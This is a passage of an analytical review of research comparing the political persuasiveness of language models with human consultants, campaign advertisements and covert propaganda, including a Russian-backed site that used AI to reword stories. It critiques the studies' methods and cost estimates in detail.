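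### Why the consultants did worse on those messages

The obvious suspicion is that Democrats don't write very good messages for right-wing positions. The researchers considered two versions of this.

One possible explanation is that the consultants put less effort into messages for positions they disliked. The researchers checked this by comparing message lengths. The consultants' right-leaning messages averaged 184 words and their left-leaning ones 188, while GPT-4's averages were between 171 and 174. These lengths don't support that explanation, but the test is weak. With a 200-word limit, a consultant would probably write close to 200 words whether or not they cared about the result. The time they spent or the number of drafts they wrote would have been better measures of effort.

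The consultants may instead have tried just as hard but been worse at arguing against their own beliefs. This explanation fits the pattern in the table well. It also fits how the profession works, since a campaign for more deportations would not normally hire a Democrat to write for it. But testing it would require Republican consultants to write for the same six positions, which the experiment didn't include. If the explanation is right, Republicans should do well on the right-leaning messages and fall behind GPT-4 on the left-leaning ones. The researchers say they had trouble recruiting conservative consultants.

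Until someone runs that experiment, the left-leaning messages are the fairer comparison, because the consultants who wrote them were doing something like their normal job. Neither GPT-4 nor the consultants were clearly more persuasive on those messages.

Alternatively, most participants may have already agreed with the left-leaning messages, leaving little room to persuade them, as with the vaccinated readers of the CDC and GPT-3 texts. The researchers say existing support may have limited the effects in their study, but they don't use this to explain the difference between left and right.

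According to the supplement to *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, GPT-4 posing as a Democrat was much more persuasive to Democrats than the consultants were. It led by 12.99 points in persuading them that elections are rigged, 8.43 points on deportations and 7.44 points in arguing against vaccine mandates. Democrats made up half the sample, so these figures and the overall leads give estimated leads among Republicans of less than a point on elections, between 1 and 2 points on deportations and more than 4 points on vaccine mandates.

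On two of the three issues, the consultants' right-leaning messages seem to have worked about as well on Republicans as GPT-4's did, and failed mainly with Democrats. Perhaps the consultants wrote messages like those a Republican campaign would send to its own supporters, while GPT-4, posing as a Democrat, may have found arguments that Democrats accept, such as complaints about money in politics or the drawing of electoral districts. This is only a guess, but readers could check it against the published messages.

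Role-play can't fully explain GPT-4's lead over the consultants among Democrats. On rigged elections, GPT-4 gained 3.71 points by posing as a Democrat. Without role-play or any information about the readers' party, it still led the consultants by about 9 points among the same readers.

### Were the conditions unfair to the consultants?

Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest reasons why the consultants may have written below their usual standard on every message. Messages of 8 to 12 sentences are unusual for people who may be more used to slogans, full-length speeches or replies in a televised debate. Consultants also often work in groups and may spend weeks or months on campaign material, which they couldn't do here.

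These explanations are plausible, but they apply to both left-leaning and right-leaning messages, so they can't explain why GPT-4 led only on the right-leaning ones. They could mean that the rough tie on left-leaning messages understates the ability of consultants, who might have won with a team and a month to prepare.

The researchers also didn't try a range of prompts to find the most persuasive one for GPT-4, and they describe no step in which someone picked its best outputs. They point out that a determined campaign could generate many messages, test them and use only the most persuasive ones. A realistic amount of preparation would therefore improve both the consultants' messages and GPT-4's, and it isn't obvious which would improve more.

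Live-chat experiments from 2026 provide some indirect evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues, a largely different team, set newer models against elite debaters, who voted on which positions they would argue, had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research and practised on real participants. The debaters still lost by 4.6 points, so models can beat skilled people who have had time to prepare and a say in what they argue. But debaters aren't consultants, and speed is an advantage in a live chat. When the researchers limited a model to human-length replies at human speed, its lead over debaters who had received further coaching disappeared. Given that result, a rough tie between GPT-4 and the consultants on the left-leaning messages is about what one would expect, because their messages were of similar length and participants saw only the finished text, so GPT-4 couldn't benefit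 from writing more or faster.

### Who readers thought had written the messages

At the end of the study, participants chose the most likely author of what they had read from a list that included a student, a politician, an activist and an AI language model. Among people who had read only consultants' messages, 25.0% chose the AI language model. The figures for GPT-4's messages were:

- 27.1% without role-play
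- 25.3% when GPT-4 posed as a Republican
- 18.8% when GPT-4 posed as a Democrat

Participants most often answered "AI language model" for both the consultants' messages and GPT-4's, so they evidently had little ability to tell the two apart.

Hackenburg and colleagues compare how many readers suspected that AI-written messages came from AI in their study and in earlier experiments that asked a similar question. The share was about 5% in early 2023, about 15% in the middle of that year and over 22% in this study. They think people had become more suspicious of all text but no better at detecting AI. Their finding that 25% of readers suspected AI when a human had written the message supports this explanation.

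This matters because readers can like a message less when they believe AI wrote it, as the label experiment with CDC and GPT-3 texts showed. Here, any such reaction would have affected the consultants' messages about as much as GPT-4's, so it probably didn't change which were more persuasive, though it could have made both less persuasive.

Participants also guessed the author's party, and they were right only 46% of the time about the party GPT-4 was posing as. The researchers suggest its role-play may have been inaccurate or stereotyped. That could be why role-play helped so little.

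### Tests since GPT-4

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of this experiment with a newer model, or a comparable test against professional speechwriters. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), based on a search up to May 2025, includes seven studies that directly compared models with people, none of which commissioned messages from consultants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models against campaign advertisements rather than messages consultants wrote to the same brief.

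There is even less research on political speech. Dolan (2026), in *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech*, reports on a study in which people rated AI-generated answers as more authentic and relevant than the ones politicians had given. These ratings don't show whether the answers changed anyone's opinion, and the comparison was with politicians answering in a debate, not speechwriters working on a draft. In a student project, *The machine and the masses*, Tasnif (2026) found that AI-generated political speech outperformed human-written speech when people heard it as audio, but that ratings depended more on who listeners thought had written it than on who had.

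*AI and Political Ad Content* (2024) is the closest thing to a follow-up. It comes from Higher Ground Labs, which funds political technology for the Democratic side. In August 2024, the organisation asked several agencies to make short video and image advertisements about abortion, meant to influence people's choice for president. The agencies produced 15 advertisements using four levels of AI involvement, and Higher Ground Labs tested them on 37,867 adults in battleground states, with a placebo as the control.

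These agencies worked under much more normal conditions than the eight consultants. According to Campaigns & Elections' *Fear Not Humans, AI Is Not Here for Your Campaign Job*, a trade-press account of the trials, firms received a creative brief and a budget of $7,500 for a video and $1,000 for an image. Advertisements that AI generated and people only reviewed at the end were the most persuasive, followed by mostly AI-made content that people had edited.

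Higher Ground Labs concludes more cautiously that AI-assisted advertisements can do as well as human-made ones, "but not consistently". That caution is justified because the trials covered only 15 advertisements across four levels of AI use, or fewer than four per level on average. The organisation also notes that teams with more AI expertise had an advantage, so a good result for heavy AI use may partly reflect the team's skill. It also has an interest in the result because it funds and promotes the technology. The trials suggest that professional budgets and familiar formats don't guarantee that people working without AI will win. They don't show what a model could do alone, because professionals helped make every advertisement.

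An earlier field test showed that chatbots saved time in writing fundraising emails, but not whether they made the emails more persuasive. In 2023, Tech for Campaigns, an organisation that helps Democrats, sent out two versions of real fundraising emails, one written by staff alone and one that staff wrote with a chatbot and then edited. Axios' *AI turbocharges campaign fundraising* (2024) reports that the emails written with Google's Bard raised 3.5 times as many dollars per hour of work as those by staff alone, and the emails written with ChatGPT 4.4 times as many. But this measure depends on writing time as well as the money raised. If staff need an hour to write an email alone and 15 minutes with a chatbot, the second email raises four times as much per hour even when both raise the same sum.

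Saving time may be reason enough for campaigns to use models. Hackenburg and colleagues thought their results could foreshadow widespread adoption by political campaigns, and consultants have since taken up AI quickly. The American Association of Political Consultants surveyed 213 of its members for *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), and 57% said they used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year before. The share was 49% among Democrats and 64% among Republicans. This doesn't confirm that models write better messages, since members most often called AI valuable for drafting internal or client material and summarising research.

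Consultants' use of chatbots makes the original experiment harder to repeat. The researchers don't describe checking that the eight consultants wrote without a chatbot in 2023, when fewer consultants probably used one. Anyone who commissions messages from consultants now would have to watch them write, or accept that a model will have partly written some of the "human" messages.

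## Do chatbots persuade more than real campaign advertisements?

The eight consultants wrote their messages for an experiment, whereas campaign advertisements were made for real campaigns. Two papers by Yale University researchers compare a few of these advertisements with chatbots. The first, from May 2025, reported a rough tie, and the second, from March 2026, reported that the chatbots were well ahead. The evidence that models overtook the professionals in the meantime is weak. Only one advertisement played properly in the second paper's experiments. On its issue, the chatbots won over the same share of people as an older chatbot had in the first paper, while the advertisement won over fewer.

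### The first paper found a rough tie

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on Prolific. The first, in December 2024, compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why undocumented immigrants should pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges. The video wasn't a campaign advertisement, but the researchers chose it because it had worked very well in an earlier study.

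The researchers randomly assigned 5,198 people to watch the video of the teacher, watch an unrelated video or chat with one of two versions of Claude. The instructions for both versions drew heavily on training materials from earlier experiments with persuasive conversations, including door-to-door canvassing. Claude had to keep each reply under 60 words, ask about the other person's views, show compassion and try a new approach if the first one failed. One version introduced itself as an AI and the other as Nicole, a teacher in El Paso, but the choice of introduction made no detectable difference.

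Participants answered on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted anyone who agreed with the policy as a supporter. Immediately afterwards, support for in-state tuition was 15.5 percentage points higher among people who had talked to Claude than in the control group, and 15.7 points higher among people who had watched the teacher. Five weeks later, the effects had fallen to 6.9 and 7.0 points.

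Real advertisements came in with the second experiment, in March 2025, which had 5,267 participants and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. There were three issues, with one advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds for each. These are the immediate effects on support for the position argued, in points:

| Position argued | Chatbot | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition | 20.3 | 19.1 |
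| The federal minimum wage should not rise to $15 an hour | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| Transgender people should be able to use the restroom that matches the gender they live as | 6.0 | 9.8 |

Across the three issues, the advertisements were more persuasive than the chatbots by 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 points in the advertisements' favor to about 2 points in the chatbots' favor. This estimate is precise enough to pass an equivalence test with bounds of 2 points either way, although the researchers didn't run one. It is therefore much better evidence that the two are equally persuasive than most findings of "no significant difference" would be.

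The chatbot and the advertisements tied only on average. The transgender-rights advertisement beat the chatbot by nearly 4 percentage points, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers used the full five-point scale instead of counting supporters, the advertisements were significantly ahead overall, by 0.06 points (p = 0.018), mostly because of that one advertisement.

### What it costs to persuade one person

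Researchers pay participants for their attention in an experiment, but a campaign has to reach people who would rather be doing something else. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated the cost per person persuaded by each method, including the cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot. They estimated $48 to $74 for chatbots and $100 for advertisements.

The figure for advertisements comes from three steps:

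1. Campaign practitioners told the researchers that YouTube advertisements had cost about $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 election, or 5 cents per view.
2. The researchers took the lasting effect in their survey to be 5 points and assumed that 1% of it would survive in real life. That leaves 0.05 points, or one person persuaded for every 2,000 views.
3. At 5 cents each, 2,000 views cost $100.

For the chatbot, they tried three ways of finding people to talk to it:

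- Advertisements on Meta's platforms that simply invited people to chat cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations. With 5 cents of computing per conversation, that is $3.68 each.
- Similar advertisements that offered $1 for a conversation brought the price down to $2.64.
- Recruiting on Prolific would cost about $2.39 per conversation.

They assumed that each conversation would have its full 5-point effect, so 20 conversations would persuade one person. This gives $74, $53 and $48.

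The comparison depends almost entirely on how much of each effect measured in the survey would remain outside it. For advertisements, the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers couldn't skip. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, for advertisements and assumed that chatbots would keep 100% of their effect.

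There are reasons for a pessimistic assumption about advertisements, since field experiments often find that campaign contact has very little effect, and experts tend to be overconfident about what persuades people. But the result is extremely sensitive to this assumption. With the median answer, an advertisement would cost about $7 per person persuaded. If the other assumptions stay the same, advertisements are cheaper than all three chatbot methods as long as they keep a little over 2% of their survey effect.

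The assumption about chatbots is also generous. In the paid Meta campaign, 59% of people who opened the chat typed nothing, so they saw only a greeting with no argument in it. The researchers counted only the 102 conversations in which the person wrote at least once. Counting only the 73 people who wrote twice would raise the cost from $53 to about $73. After comparing transcripts, the researchers also concede that people on Prolific engaged more readily with the chatbot than people who came from Meta.

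Another problem is that the 5 points come from the first experiment, which used the three-minute teacher video. Nobody followed up the people who saw the short advertisements, so the $100 figure combines the lasting effect of a long video with the price of a short one. The researchers also refer to votes, but they measured support for a tuition policy.

The prices of exposure are more reliable than the costs per person persuaded. One conversation cost as much as 48 to 74 views of an advertisement, so it would need to be 48 to 74 times as persuasive as one view in real life to be worth buying. The supply of people to talk to is also limited. Prolific had around 110,000 active users in the United States, and fewer than 1% of the 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta advertisement wrote two messages.

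These obstacles matter much less for someone who controls a chatbot that people already use than for a campaign that has to buy each conversation. The only cost in the researchers' calculation is then the 5 cents of computing, or $1 per person persuaded on the same generous assumptions.

### The second paper put chatbots ahead

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with newer models. Their Study 1, in August 2025, tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, xAI's Grok 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with 12,988 participants on Prolific. The chatbots argued for the same positions as before on in-state tuition and the minimum wage.

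On tuition, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points on average and the advertisement by 13.5. All four models raised support more than the advertisement did, from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison was randomised within one study, and the 6.8-point gap between the chatbot average and the advertisement is far too large to be due to chance. Dropout was higher in the chatbot groups, but by less than 2 percentage points, which is too little to explain the gap.

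The chatbot's instructions also mattered. Half of the chatbot participants talked to a model told only to persuade, and the other half to one told to rely on information. The information prompt had worked best in another team's earlier research, but here it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive. With that prompt, GPT-4.1 raised support for the tuition policy by 16.0 points, compared with 13.5 for the advertisement, a difference that could be due to chance.

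The tuition advertisement was the same 43-second video as in the 2025 paper. It raised support by 19.1 points in March 2025 but by only 13.5 in August. The chatbot effect was 20.3 points both times, so by this measure the chatbots' new lead comes from the drop in the advertisement's effect.

The models may still have improved. The August participants may have been harder to persuade by any method, so the chatbots would have had to be more persuasive to reach 20.3 points again. These participants were slightly more favourable to the policy beforehand, which left a little less room for change. On the full five-point scale, the chatbots' effect rose from 0.48 to 0.57, while the advertisement's fell from 0.51 to 0.42.

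But the canvassing-style instructions were also gone, and the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, compared with 281 in March. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability made models substantially more persuasive. Their experiment can't separate the effect of those gains from the effects of the new instructions and longer replies, and it didn't include an older model for comparison.

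### The missing minimum-wage advertisement

In the minimum wage experiment, a technical fault showed a blank page to the people who should have watched the advertisement. The researchers reasonably moved them into the control group, but this left no advertisement group to compare with the chatbots. The chatbots raised opposition to increasing the minimum wage by 13.6 points. The paper gives 5.9 points for the advertisement, although nobody in the experiment saw it.

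In place of the missing result, the researchers used their March 2025 estimate of the same advertisement's effect, which was 9.7 points. Because the two samples differed somewhat, they adjusted the old estimate to fit the new sample, which reduced it to 5.9 points.

The adjustment is called reweighting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an advertisement moves Democrats by 4 points and Republicans by 14. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the average effect is 9 points. To estimate the average effect in a sample that is 70% Democratic and 30% Republican, researchers can give each Democrat in the old sample more weight and each Republican less, so that the weighted sample has those proportions. The average is then 7 points (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 14), and researchers don't need to show the advertisement to anyone again. *A Framework for Generalization and Transportation of Causal Estimates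 Under Covariate Shift* (Lal, Zheng and Ejdemyr, 2023) calls this "transportation" of an estimate to another sample.

Chen and colleagues matched the samples on ten characteristics at once. They used a Hájek-style estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of people, so the result is still a proper average.

Reweighting works if people who are alike on the measured characteristics would respond alike in both samples, but often they don't. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, examined 680 studies in which teams at 65 sites repeated the same experiments. Even after adjustment for measured differences such as age, education and politics, results from one site predicted those at another less reliably than the statistics implied. They also found that, on a comparable scale, the unmeasured differences were often smaller than the measured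 ones. This is mildly reassuring here because the two Prolific samples were quite similar.

However, that similarity makes the size of the correction surprising. Women made up 57% of the older sample and 62% of the newer one, the average ages were 41 and 40, and the political differences were modest. Yet the correction reduced the estimated effect by about 40%. The ten characteristics include opinions on guns, abortion and immigration, but not on the minimum wage, although the researchers had asked about it in both studies. The reported margin of error also halved, whereas reweighting usually makes an estimate less precise because some participants count more than others.

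Without the adjustment, the chatbots probably still lead, but by an estimated 3.9 points instead of 7.7 (95% interval roughly 0.5 to 7.3).

The paper doesn't test the reweighting method on the tuition advertisement, which has a measured result from both dates. If the same reweighting turned the March figure of 19.1 into something near 13.5, the minimum-wage figure would be much more believable.

### Newer models, but no advertisement

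Study 2, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. It had a control group but left out the campaign advertisements, because older models had already outperformed them and the researchers considered their existing estimates reliable. They were too confident in those estimates, given the blank page and the fall in the tuition advertisement's effect.

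The average effects were 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. These figures are not comparable with those for the advertisements in the earlier experiments, because each chatbot in Study 2 argued against what the participant already believed, so everyone could shift toward its position. In Study 1, everyone on an issue heard the same side, including people who already agreed with it.

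The results also depended on which side the chatbot took. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support for in-state tuition by 31.4 points among opponents of the policy but reduced it by 7.1 points among supporters. Chen and colleagues caution that the two groups contain different people, so the models may not be better at arguing for liberal positions. Neither paper tested an advertisement against in-state tuition, so it is unclear whether professional advertisements for that side would also have a smaller effect.

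### Comparisons with advertisements from other studies

A more famous claim about chatbots and advertisements comes from *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. They write that the effects were larger than those typically observed from video advertisements, but they didn't show anyone an advertisement. In the US experiment, according to David Rand, one of the researchers, the model moved people by a couple of points on a 0–100 scale. He told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially more than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

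The press reported this as a multiple. Ynetnews' *AI bots sway voters four times more than campaign ads, studies show* attributes that figure to this study and another published at the same time, but neither study tested campaign advertisements.

In such an indirect comparison, the chatbot's effect comes from one experiment and the advertisement's from an older one. Even if both experiments are sound, random assignment only makes the groups within each one alike. The experiments can differ in their participants, year, candidates, question wording and how closely participants had to pay attention, and any of these differences could produce a gap between the two effects. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the chatbot experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may also have affected their answers.

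The tuition advertisement shows how much this can matter. If the researchers had tested only chatbots in August 2025 and borrowed the advertisement's effect from March, they would have compared 20.3 with 19.1 and reported another tie. The randomised comparison gave a gap of 6.8 points. The two tests of the advertisement used the same video, question and recruitment platform, and were only five months apart. Comparisons across countries, years and elections could easily be further off, and with effects this small, a slight error can greatly change a multiple such as "four times".

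Chen and colleagues make much the same criticism of Lin and colleagues and of *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), which also compared models with published advertisement effects. Chen and colleagues' own minimum-wage comparison is also indirect, but its two samples are much more closely matched.

### How far one advertisement can stand for a profession

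The 2026 paper's claim that models "outperform standard campaign advertisements" depends on two advertisements, only one of which participants watched. Both had already appeared in the 2025 paper, so the two papers cover three advertisements in total, one per issue.

With thousands of participants, the researchers could estimate the effect of each video fairly precisely, but not the effects of videos they didn't choose. Campaigns produce good and bad advertisements, and often test several versions before paying to run one. The researchers say they picked the teacher video for its strong record, but give no such reason for the three advertisements. The 13.5 points could therefore be typical of advertisements about immigrant tuition, or well above or below what a good campaign would achieve. Showing each participant one advertisement picked at random from twenty or thirty on the same issue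 would answer this, and would need few extra participants.

The formats also differed. At an ordinary speaking pace, a 43-second video has room for a little over 100 words. The chatbots wrote a median of 614, while participants typed 68, and a conversation could last more than eight minutes. The chatbot could also find out why someone objected and answer that objection. The experiment didn't test these differences separately, so it can't show whether the chatbots' lead came from better arguments, more arguments, or the back-and-forth.

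Extra length alone may not explain much. The three-minute teacher video raised support for in-state tuition by 15.7 points, less than the 19.1 points for the 43-second advertisement in the next experiment, although the two experiments had different participants. Conversation may not explain much either. Argyle and colleagues found that a model was not clearly more persuasive when it interacted with readers or tailored its message to them than when it gave them a generic message. A live canvasser would be a closer human comparison for a chatbot than any video.

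### What a campaign can conclude

The difference in format may not be a flaw in the comparison for someone deciding how to spend a campaign's money, because the ability to answer questions is part of what the campaign would be buying with a chatbot. A strategist could reasonably conclude that a person willing to spend several minutes discussing a policy with a chatbot will probably be persuaded at least as much as a person who watches one short advertisement about it, if both are paying attention. The evidence that the chatbot persuades more is good for one video on one issue, but much weaker beyond that.

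It's also unclear how long the lead would last. The 2026 experiments measured opinion only immediately afterwards. In the first 2025 experiment, more than half of the effect on support for in-state tuition had faded after five weeks, for both the chatbot and the teacher video.

These results give a campaign little reason to move its advertising budget into chatbots. Even if a conversation is 1.5 times as persuasive as an advertisement, as it was on tuition in August 2025, it costs at least 48 times as much to obtain. At the researchers' prices, the advertisement would still be the cheaper way to persuade people if it kept more than about 3% of its effect outside the survey, even if the conversation kept all of its effect.

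## Is machine-written propaganda as persuasive as the real thing?

Covert propaganda is political material whose publishers hide who is behind it, often by posing as an independent news outlet. In the main experiment comparing machine-written and real propaganda, GPT-3's articles were almost as persuasive as those from real campaigns. But nobody had shown that the real articles worked, and reading one in a survey is very different from coming across it online. A later study found that a Russian-backed website published far more after it switched to AI in 2023, and that readers found its articles about as convincing as before.

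### Six articles from real campaigns

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, started with six English-language articles of 151 to 308 words. Journalists or researchers had traced them to covert campaigns, probably from Iran or Russia. Goldstein and colleagues summarised the main point of each article in a sentence, which they called its thesis:

- Most US drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians, not terrorists.
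- By imposing sanctions on Iran and Russia, the US has gained control over European companies and governments.
- The US faked reports of a Syrian chemical attack to justify its own attack on an air base.
- Western sanctions have led to a shortage of medical supplies in Syria.
- The US carried out attacks in Syria to gain control of an oil-rich region.
- Saudi Arabia committed to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border.

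Several of these claims are false or debatable, as the researchers point out.

GPT-3 wrote three articles on each topic, or 18 in all. The researchers gave it the main point of the original and some examples of the genre. They discarded outputs that were much too short or too long, but didn't otherwise choose among them.

In December 2021, 8,221 US adults took the survey. They first said how much they agreed with four randomly chosen theses out of the six, without reading anything about them. These answers served as the control data. They then read one article on each of the other two topics, written by either the propagandists or GPT-3, and said how much they agreed with those theses.

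The main outcome was the percentage of people who agreed or strongly agreed with a thesis. The researchers also scored the answers from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 100 ("strongly agree") in steps of 25, and found similar patterns. The percentage is easier to understand, but it doesn't capture some changes of opinion, such as a move from "strongly disagree" to "disagree". Few Americans can have had firm views about Saudi money for the border wall, so many participants were probably at "neither agree nor disagree", only one step from being counted as persuaded.

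The averages give equal weight to each topic and to each of GPT-3's articles, so GPT-3's average includes its failures. The propagandists' average probably includes fewer failures, since someone had already decided that each original was worth publishing.

| What participants read | Agreed with the thesis | Gain over no article |
|---|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% | – |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 points |
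| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% | 19.1 points |
| GPT-3, without off-topic articles | 45.6% | 21.2 points |
| GPT-3, edited prompt | 46.4% | 22.0 points |
| GPT-3, edited prompt and best article per topic | 52.7% | 28.3 points |

Without human help, GPT-3's articles had 83% of the originals' persuasive effect. That is a strong result for a model from 2020 that often failed to produce a usable vaccine message. On most topics, each of its articles was about as persuasive as the original, but a few did much worse, including one on Syrian oil and two on the border wall. Both GPT-3's articles and the originals had fairly consistent effects across demographic groups and political leanings.

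### What human help added

In one comparison, a person read GPT-3's 18 articles and discarded two that didn't make the intended claim. This raised agreement to 45.6%, which was no longer significantly different from the originals' 47.4%. In a policy brief for Stanford University, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) attribute the gap to these off-topic articles. That slightly overstates their effect, because discarding them only reduced the gap from 3.9 percentage points to 1.8.

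Because removing the two articles raised the overall average by 2.1 points, they must have scored about 19 points below the other GPT-3 articles on the same topics. A typical GPT-3 article gained about that much, so the two probably had almost no effect.

In another comparison, the researchers imitated a propagandist who had help from a fluent English speaker. They stated the main point more clearly in the prompt and corrected the typos and grammatical errors in the example propaganda. Agreement was 46.4%, again not significantly different from the figure for the originals. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 was "as persuasive as" the originals in both comparisons, but a non-significant difference alone doesn't establish that.

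Discarding off-topic articles seems fair, because any editor would do it and the originals had presumably passed some editor too. The comparison behind the 52.7% figure seems less fair, because the researchers edited the prompt and then used only the article on each topic that had produced the most agreement in the survey.

Tom Stafford, who reviewed the paper in his newsletter *Reasonable People*, thinks this comparison means nothing, because discarding the worst-performing articles has to raise the average. He's right that the comparison can't show that GPT-3 beat the propagandists. Some of the winning articles probably did well by chance, and the human side had only one article per topic to select from. Still, a real campaign could test its articles on a panel and publish the winners. To find out how much this would help, the researchers would need to show the winning articles to new participants,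 and select from several propagandist-written articles per topic as well.

Stanford's AI institute, HAI, omitted this distinction when it reported the study. *The Disinformation Machine* (2024) attributes the figure of nearly 53% to editing the prompt and discarding articles that failed to make the point. It claims that AI propaganda with some human help is more effective than human propaganda, but doesn't mention that this claim depends on selecting the best performers.

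### Did the articles change anyone's mind?

Stafford has doubts about what the result means, but no complaint about how the researchers carried out the study. They preregistered it and shared their data, code and articles, and he is 90% sure that he would get the same result if he repeated it.

Participants read an article that made a claim and were then asked whether they agreed with it. People who had never thought about the subject might reasonably say yes because they had just read that it was so. Researchers call this a demand effect, in which participants give the answer that seems to be expected of them. Stafford also points out that nobody knows whether participants would have bet money on their answers or changed their vote, or whether the effect lasted beyond the survey.

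These objections cast more doubt on the 23-point effect than on the comparison between GPT-3 and the propagandists. Participants faced the same situation whoever had written the article, so a demand effect should have raised agreement by about the same amount for both. But if most of the effect came from people repeating what they had just read, the comparison mainly tested whether an article stated its claim clearly, which takes much less skill than changing someone's mind. The near-zero effect of the two off-topic articles fits this explanation, but it also fits real persuasion, since an article can't persuade people of something it doesn't mention.

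The study's topics probably made large effects easier to get. Goldstein told Stanford HAI that the study used foreign policy issues that people may know little about and may not have made up their minds on, and that AI propaganda might do less to change which of two presidential candidates people prefer.

An experiment with more familiar claims suggests he was right to be cautious. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) took posts from two American disinformation campaigns. One claimed that the 2020 election was stolen, and the other that an elite had used COVID-19 for profit and power. Such campaigns often repeat the same text. The researchers had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the posts so that they would look like the work of different people, then compared how the copied and paraphrased versions affected 1,200 participants.

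Neither the paraphrases nor the copies significantly increased belief in the claims. On a six-point scale, belief in the exact claim was 0.13 points higher among people who saw the paraphrases than in the control group, and 0.01 points higher among people who saw the copies. The paraphrases did make participants think that more people believed the campaign's broader story. The copies had no significant effect on this, but the difference between the two could easily have been due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, the paraphrases increased belief more among Republicans, who already believed the claims more than Democrats did.

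The human-written messages here were text the campaigns had copied and pasted, which may not have been professional work, and a set of short posts differs from an article. Even so, these results fall far short of doubling the share of people who agree.

### Propaganda as a professional baseline

The six originals are realistic archival messages, but not necessarily good ones. Nobody had measured their effects before the experiment, and Goldstein and colleagues don't say who wrote them or whether the writers had any training. Only 38.7% of participants found the originals trustworthy, and 52.4% thought they were well written. GPT-3's articles did at least as well on both questions, but the researchers concede that the originals may not set a very high standard.

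Researchers can only study propaganda campaigns that somebody has exposed, and these may be clumsier than the ones that stay hidden. The sample also has only six original articles, so one or two poor ones could noticeably lower the average.

As with other archival messages, the test may also not match the writers' goals. Some of the originals made several points, and Goldstein and colleagues had to choose one to ask about, which they also gave to GPT-3 in its instructions. An Iranian article might have been very good at making readers distrust the US government in general, but only moderately good at convincing them of the one claim in the survey. The researchers recognised that this could favour GPT-3, so they also asked about trustworthiness and writing style. But those ratings don't show what else the originals persuaded people to believe. A broader question, such as how much participants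 trusted the US government, would have been a better check.

A survey also leaves out much of what propagandists have to do, such as attracting readers. Participants in the experiment had to read the articles, and learned only afterwards that the articles came from propaganda sources. Goldstein told The Debrief that realistic articles have limited impact if they appear on "news websites that nobody visits". He also warned against assuming that a campaign is effective because it uses AI.

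It's hard to say how much it would have mattered if readers had known the source. In *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 Americans debate with GPT-4o, introduced as either an American or a Chinese chatbot. People trusted the chatbot less beforehand in some respects when it was labelled Chinese, but the researchers found no reliable sign that it was less persuasive. With about 200 people per label, they could have missed a moderate difference. Readers may also react more strongly to learning that a news article comes from a hostile government than to learning where a company built a chatbot.

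According to *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of Chinese influencers on TikTok, Mattingly and colleagues surveyed audiences in 19 countries and showed that watching CGTN, China's international television channel, shifts attitudes towards China. CGTN's videos would be a better baseline than six articles of unknown quality, because researchers would already know that the professionals' work had some effect. But that study also showed people the material, so it didn't measure how many would have chosen to watch.

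### A Russian-backed site adopts AI

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied propagandists who had started using AI. The propagandists ran DC Weekly, a site with invented journalists that looked like a Washington news outlet. In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. Before the operators knew they had been discovered, Wack and colleagues had collected nearly everything the site had published.

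Until 20 September 2023, DC Weekly copied its stories almost word for word, mostly from the American opinion site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that date, its operators used a language model to reword stories, but many still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories on Fox News or in Russian state media. The operators didn't always check the results, and some articles were published with the model's notes about the political slant it had been asked for. One note named GPT-3, though a model's description of itself isn't reliable proof.

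The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles per day as before. This comparison leaves out the two months before the switch, when output had fallen sharply, because including them would have exaggerated the increase.

Faster writing can't fully explain the increase, since copying an article takes even less work than having a model rewrite it. The leftover notes show that the operators also used AI to score stories for importance, which probably helped them choose what to publish. They could also use more sources, because a model can translate a Russian story or add a cynical tone to a neutral one, while a site that copies its stories has to find ones that already have the right slant.

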